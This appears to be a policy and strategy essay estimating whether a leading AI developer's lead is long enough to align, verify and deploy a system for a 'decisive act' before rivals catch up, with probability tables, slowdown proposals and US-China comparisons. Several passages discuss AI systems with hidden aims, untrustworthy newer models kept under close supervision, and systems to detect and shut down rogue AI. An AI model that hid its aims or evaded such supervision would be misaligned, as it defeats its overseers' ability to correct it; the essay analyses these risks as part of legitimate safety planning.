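Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra explains that a model's capability depends on research ideas and the computing power used to train it. If AI speeds up only the ideas, they have to come two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.

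The ideas depend in turn on researchers' work and on experiments, which need chips. Cotra assumes that ideas grow with the square root of each, so work and experiments matter equally. With the same chips, finding ideas twice as fast takes four times as much work, and three times as fast takes nine times as much. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

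If aligning and verifying depend on experiments to a similar degree, researchers who work ten times faster might only triple the pace of that work. The 14-month schedule would then fall to about 6.7 months, not 4.1. The leader could shorten it further by moving chips from other work to safety. Anthropic has plenty to move, since it used only about 6 per cent of its research computing power for safety in a sample week in July, according to Raj.

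The gains also vary a lot from task to task. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small model. Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. But when METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a training program that people had already optimized in dozens of steps, the models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

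*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. If this comparison is right, the leader could progress quickly while its AI makes all the advances it can, then slow down until it has a better AI.

### When acceleration keeps itself going

Speeding up AI research doesn't necessarily lead to further speedups. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power.

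By their estimates, doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 ECI points to the next model. Doubling it again takes about twice as much research effort, because discoveries get harder to find. So for progress to accelerate by itself, those 4.5 points have to make research at least twice as productive, which is a gain of about 15 per cent per point.

The actual gain seems to be about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If AI had since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point would be:

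- 4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 0.09, or 9 per cent

This is probably an overestimate, because people tend to exaggerate how much AI helps them and research also needs experiments. But it is an average over a period in which the gains were growing, and the newer estimate of 12 times gives a rough idea of the recent rate. If the speed-up tripled from four to 12 between March and October, while Anthropic's models gained between eight and 16 points, it grew by between 7 and 14 per cent per point. The top of that range is just below the requirement, although the two estimates come from different surveys of people's impressions.

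All these figures are very uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Anthropic's pace could have doubled even if the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics. If the number is above one, each improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI; if it is below one, the effects die away, though progress can still be fast for other reasons. The number can pass one before anybody notices an acceleration, so a leader might have a self-sustaining advantage for a while without knowing it.

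Such an advantage might not last. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training depends on two processes and AI improves only one. If each process uses half the computing power, cutting one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to computing power. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

### Can a short lead become decisive?

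If the act needs little equipment, faster AI research could make a short lead sufficient. In the illustration, a six-month lead is too short for a 14-month plan. But if aligning and verifying become ten times faster and the rival doesn't speed up before the threshold, the plan takes 4.1 months and the leader finishes with almost two months to spare. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a small difference in technical skill could lead to a large difference in power between firms or countries. A rival that could have resisted a slightly better system might be unable to resist a much better one.

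The leader may also be able to keep its advantage private. Companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so rivals may not see the acceleration until it has been under way for months. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that participants in an expert workshop disagreed about how likely extreme acceleration is, but concluded that automated AI research could cause a major strategic surprise.

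But a leader can't safely use its whole lead in points. If it is 21 points above the threshold after six months, it got there by training newer models, and it has to align and verify each one before using it to carry out the act. If it stops to make one version safe, it has to rely on that version while its newer, more capable models remain untrustworthy. It could use the newer models for research under close supervision, but people would have to check the results, which takes time.

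AI might also speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making software run faster. Evidence that a system has no hidden aims is much harder to check. Suppose that AI research triples in speed for everyone as the leader crosses the threshold, but alignment and verification only double in speed. The 14-month plan then takes 8.5 months, while the six-month lead shrinks to two months. The leader is still six and a half months short, compared with eight before the acceleration.

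A limited supply of chips could either reduce or protect a leader's advantage. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements in training methods help mainly developers with a lot of computing power. That would slow a leader that couldn't get more chips, but it would also make the leader's methods less useful to a rival with fewer. Local opposition is already making data centres harder to build. At least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and losing a data centre it needed would delay a leader however fast its AI could do research.

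## The required total against the observed leads

Only the fastest of the illustrative schedules fits within the usual gap between American and Chinese models, and none fits within the usual gap between American developers. The table shows how many spare months the leader would have. A minus sign means the rival reaches the threshold before enforcement starts.

| Schedule | Required lead | Median stay in first place (1.6 months) | American rival catches up (3 months) | China, low (4 months) | China, middle (6 months) | China, high (9 months) |
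|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stage in sequence | 31 months | −29.4 | −28 | −27 | −25 | −22 |
| Stages overlap | 15 months | −13.4 | −12 | −11 | −9 | −6 |
| Stages overlap, one month of building | 14 months | −12.4 | −11 | −10 | −8 | −5 |
| The same, with safety work ten times faster | 4.1 months | −2.5 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +1.9 | +4.9 |

The fastest schedule takes about three days longer than a four-month gap allows. Including the month for the decision to act brings it to 5.1 months. If safety work only triples in speed because of a shortage of chips for experiments, the schedule takes 6.7 months, or 7.7 with the decision, and fits only if China's lag is near the top of the range.

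Three months is a better measure of the lead over an American rival than the median stay in first place, because a stay also ends when a company replaces its own model. A decisive act could just about fit within three months if every stage went well. If nothing has to be built, the low estimates add up to two months, or three including the time to make the decision.

### Why an American company usually sets the deadline

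American developers usually match each other's best public models in about three months, while most estimates of the Chinese lag run from four to nine months. Another American company would therefore normally be the first to catch up with an American developer preparing a decisive act. A Chinese developer would be first only if every closer American competitor were restrained.

Several competitors make this harder. If three each have a 70 per cent chance of taking longer than the plan, and their progress is independent, the chance that all three do is 0.7³, or 34 per cent. A leader also can't safely ignore the company in third place. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that other companies would struggle to catch up, which would leave the leader with one close rival. But by November Google had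 briefly passed every public OpenAI model on the Epoch index.

A merger would turn two competitors into one project, or a government could direct them both. OpenAI seems open to some form of public control. It wrote in its blueprint for a federal framework that democratic processes should determine the pace of AI, rather than any single laboratory or company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

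The American government showed little interest in slowing anyone down that September, and President Trump opposed the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Even a government that supported coordination would have to do more than set common standards, because a company could follow them all and still approach the threshold by training better models.

### The odds when both times are uncertain

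Subtracting one time from the other ignores the uncertainty in both. The plan might go unusually well, or the rival might run into trouble. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that both times are lognormally distributed, as the ratio of actual to estimated time was in some earlier research on IT projects.

Each curve has a median and a spread, which is the standard deviation of the time's logarithm. If the required lead has a median of 18 months and a spread of 0.6, it has about a two-thirds chance of being between 10 and 33 months. If the available lead has a median of six months and a spread of 0.5, it has the same chance of being between 3.6 and 9.9 months, which is close to the range of estimates for China.

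If the two times are independent, the calculation is:

- *z* = ln(median available lead / median required lead) / √(0.6² + 0.5²)
- chance that the lead is long enough = the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*

If the lead is six months and the plan takes 18, *z* is −1.10 / 0.78 = −1.41, and the chance that the lead is long enough is 8 per cent. If the plan takes nine months, the chance is 30 per cent.

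| Median required lead | Median available lead of 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | 34% | 69% | 92% |
| 9 months | 8% | 30% | 64% |
| 18 months | 1% | 8% | 30% |
| 31 months | under 1% | 2% | 11% |

The chance depends only on the ratio of the two medians, so halving the required lead raises it as much as doubling the available lead. But the required lead is much less certain. The next table starts with the 18-month plan and the six-month lead and changes one input at a time.

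| Input | Range | Chance that the lead is long enough |
|---|---|---|
| Median required lead | 31 to 4.1 months | 2% to 69% |
| Median available lead | 4 to 9 months | 3% to 19% |
| Spread of the required lead | 0.3 to 1.0 | 3% to 16% |

The median required lead affects the odds most by far, so a better estimate of how long alignment, verification and building take would help a leader more than better measurements of the gap with China. A wider spread improves the odds here because a leader that expects to finish late can succeed only if something surprising happens. It would worsen the odds for a leader that expected to finish early.

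The two times may not be independent, because faster AI research could shorten both. The plan would then be most likely to go quickly when the rival is also quick. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two times, the chance falls from 8 to 2 per cent for the 18-month plan and from 30 to 23 per cent for the nine-month plan. A 10 per cent chance that a rival immediately steals the threshold system would also cut the nine-month plan's original 30 per cent to 27.

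### How large a lead people think is enough

The clearest number comes from people close to MIRI, in the note introducing Soares's *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, which calls for a lead of more than a year, counting ideas the leading group has kept to itself. On the numbers above, a year is a low estimate. If the median lead is 12 months, the 15-month schedule has a 39 per cent chance of finishing in time.

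Most of the debate in 2026 was about how much a leader could slow down without being overtaken. Slowing down is a different use of a lead from carrying out a decisive act, but it uses up the same months. Qian quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. Amodei therefore wants to make that lead as large as possible.

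Amodei also thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment. But the American lead over China is probably six to eight months. By his argument, democracies acting alone could gain eight months at most, and the rest would have to come from a larger lead or from an agreement with China.

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. He suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Amodei argues America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. thezvi agrees, and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei believes.

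Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary because the American lead is nowhere near that long. His group's model also gives some idea of what smaller measures would achieve:

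| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer waiting period assumes the period starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. If only American companies had to wait, these delays would shorten their lead over China.

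On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it could comfortably slow down. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. This is an anecdote, but she sees the same attitude in American policies, which seem to assume that a larger lead is always better. If nobody says how large a lead is enough, the need to get further ahead can always justify postponing a slowdown.

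In the probability calculation, a plan has a 90 per cent chance of finishing in time if the median available lead is about 2.7 times its median required lead. That is 11 months for the 4.1-month schedule and 41 months for the 15-month one. A government could reasonably accept worse odds if it thought doing nothing was more dangerous, but it would have to say so.

### When an early lead lasts

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models what happens after one economic bloc gets ahead in AI. It tracks the gaps between blocs in AI quality, AI adoption, and computing hardware. The follower's imitation and investment tend to close these gaps, but better AI leads to wider adoption, which gives the leader experience it can use to improve its AI.

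If hardware isn't scarce and both gaps would otherwise close by themselves, they grow when:

- effect of use on quality × effect of quality on use > closing rate of the quality gap × closing rate of the use gap

Sytsma gives the leader the same six-month head start in several hypothetical scenarios. In one, the two effects are weak (0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005) and both gaps close quickly (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625), so the follower catches up. In another, the effects are very strong (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) and outweigh the closing rates (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so the leader pulls far ahead even though the follower imitates it quickly and AI is only about as productive as a person. In a third, AI speeds up its own improvement, and the gap also grows. In a fourth, scarce hardware helps keep the gap from growing without limit.

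A six-month lead can therefore disappear or become overwhelming, depending on feedback that nobody has measured well. This doesn't lengthen the available lead. The model covers 20 years and assumes that nobody loses control of an AI system. The leader's economy might eventually be 100 times as large as its rival's, but the rival could still have built a dangerous system within the first year.

### One act or many smaller changes

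Some people who work on AI safety think nobody should plan a single decisive act. They would prefer many institutions and countries to make the world safe through a series of smaller changes. For example, companies and governments could gradually make the internet, satellites and household devices much harder for an AI to attack, and add systems that detect rogue AI and shut it down. No single project would then change the whole world at once, and a mistake in one part would be easier to correct.

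Defenders of planning for a decisive act reply that such proposals sound gentler mainly because they are vague. Somebody would have to run the shutdown system and decide what to do about countries that refused to let it monitor their computers. A proposal that included those details might look as alarming as a decisive act.

They also distinguish the risk that a project causes a disaster from the risk that a disaster happens at all. When American regulators restricted COVID-19 testing early in the pandemic, they reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the shortage of tests did much more harm. Similarly, extra approvals could make a careful AI project less likely to cause a catastrophe while giving a careless one time to overtake it. These defenders object to making acts a forbidden topic, because researchers would then have no plan ready if an act turned out to be necessary. They don't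 object to gradual processes as such.

The two sides disagree partly about how suddenly AI will become dangerous. Many small changes can add up if capabilities grow smoothly and institutions have time to react, but they may be of little use if they are still unfinished when a system suddenly becomes far more capable than the ones before it. Someone who thinks the present course will almost certainly fail also has more reason to accept a risky act.

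A gradual process can start years before the threshold, while a decisive act can't begin until the leader has a system able to perform it. But the process still has to persuade the nearest rival in time. If it persuades 20 per cent of the remaining careless developers each year, about 51 per cent of the original group are still careless after three years. If the nearest rival is among them, the leader's available lead is no longer than before.

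The choice also affects how much a company has to hide. A company can openly help write security standards or train inspectors, but preparing to stop its competitors by itself would probably require secrecy, which makes outside checks on the system harder.

### Whether preparation shortens the lead

Preparing an act early reduces the required lead but may also reduce the available one. A rival that notices could spend more on AI, take more safety risks, try to steal the leader's system, or get ready to block the act. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises a similar objection to Amodei, asking how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

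China's reaction to Amodei's first essay suggests this concern is serious. Besides proposing to slow AI down, he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to restrict its access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded with hostility. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. If a public essay about slowing down got this response, preparations to stop Chinese AI development would probably get a much stronger one.

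But angry statements don't speed up AI research. Chinese developers already have strong reasons to catch up, and a shortage of chips limits them more than a lack of motivation does. None of this shows that the essay shortened the American lead. A rival could more easily respond by protecting its computing sites or increasing its spying, because neither requires better AI.

Sytsma finds that a follower's efforts to restore the balance work much better while the economic gap is small. A rival that expected the leader to pull away would therefore have reason to respond as soon as it saw the preparations.

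Because the odds depend on the ratio of the two medians, preparation helps only if it shortens the required lead by a larger proportion than the rival's reaction shortens the available lead. Cutting the required lead from 18 months to nine helps unless the rival's reaction also halves the available lead. If preparation cuts the required lead from 18 months to 12 but the rival's reaction cuts the available lead from six months to four, the chance remains 8 per cent.

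Some preparation is much less provocative than the rest. Better alignment tests, secure data centres and outside evaluators are useful whether or not the developer ever attempts a decisive act, so rivals have little reason to see them as a threat. Rivals have more reason to see a large factory for machines with no obvious customer as one. The less provocative preparation is also often more useful, because safety work takes up most of the shorter schedules.

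### Four ways to close the shortfall

The 15-month schedule is nine months too long for a six-month lead. The table compares several ways of improving the odds. It treats each total as a median, uses the same spreads as before, and assumes that every closer American competitor is restrained.

| Change | Median required lead | Median available lead | Chance that the lead is long enough |
|---|---|---|---|
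| None | 15 months | 6 months | 12% |
| Less demanding act | 11.5 months | 6 months | 20% |
| Longer lead | 15 months | 13 months | 43% |
| Earlier preparation | 6 months | 6 months | 50% |
| Agreed slowdown of one year | 15 months | 18 months | 59% |
| Earlier preparation and a longer lead | 6 months | 13 months | 84% |

**A less demanding act** might require only orders from a few cooperating governments and two weeks of enforcement work afterward, with no new equipment. This saves three and a half months, but aligning and verifying the system still takes 11 months. A developer could also use its whole lead to make its own system safe instead of trying to stop its rivals, as in Greenblatt's Plan C, where the lead is two to nine months. That is more realistic, but it leaves the rivals free to build a dangerous system later.

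A longer lead would require Chinese developers to learn less from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six to seven, if it couldn't follow American work so closely. The estimate draws on an Institute for Progress calculation in which America's advantage in computing power alone would produce a 13-month lead and distillation recovers about half of it. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. Even a 14-month lead would be slightly shorter than the 15-month schedule.

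The United States might also be able to rebuild a lead after using it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. If the American laboratory stopped for six months and lost its whole lead, it would then gain 0.9 months on its rival every month and recover the six months in a little under seven. This works only if the laboratory stops before the threshold and still has its chip advantage afterwards. Parrack also warns that no lead is reliable while China can steal or distil models.

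**Earlier preparation** has to include the safety work to shorten the schedule much. Finishing all the equipment before the threshold would cut only one month from the 15-month schedule. To get down to six months, the developer has to leave at most three months of alignment and verification until after the threshold, and start the 12-month building project at least nine months before it. Much of the safety work can't start early enough if the worst problems appear only in the finished system. Faster AI researchers could make up some of the difference, unless they help the rival just as much.

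An agreed slowdown improves the odds more than any other single change, and only it could give researchers the many years Lifland thinks they need. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

The table assumes that the rival stops for a year while the leader keeps aligning its system and preparing the act. A rival government would be unlikely to agree to that unless it had a say in what the leader was preparing. It would also want inspectors in American data centres, just as the United States would want them in Chinese ones. But if both governments accepted inspections and kept their developers below the threshold, they could extend the agreement instead of carrying out the act.
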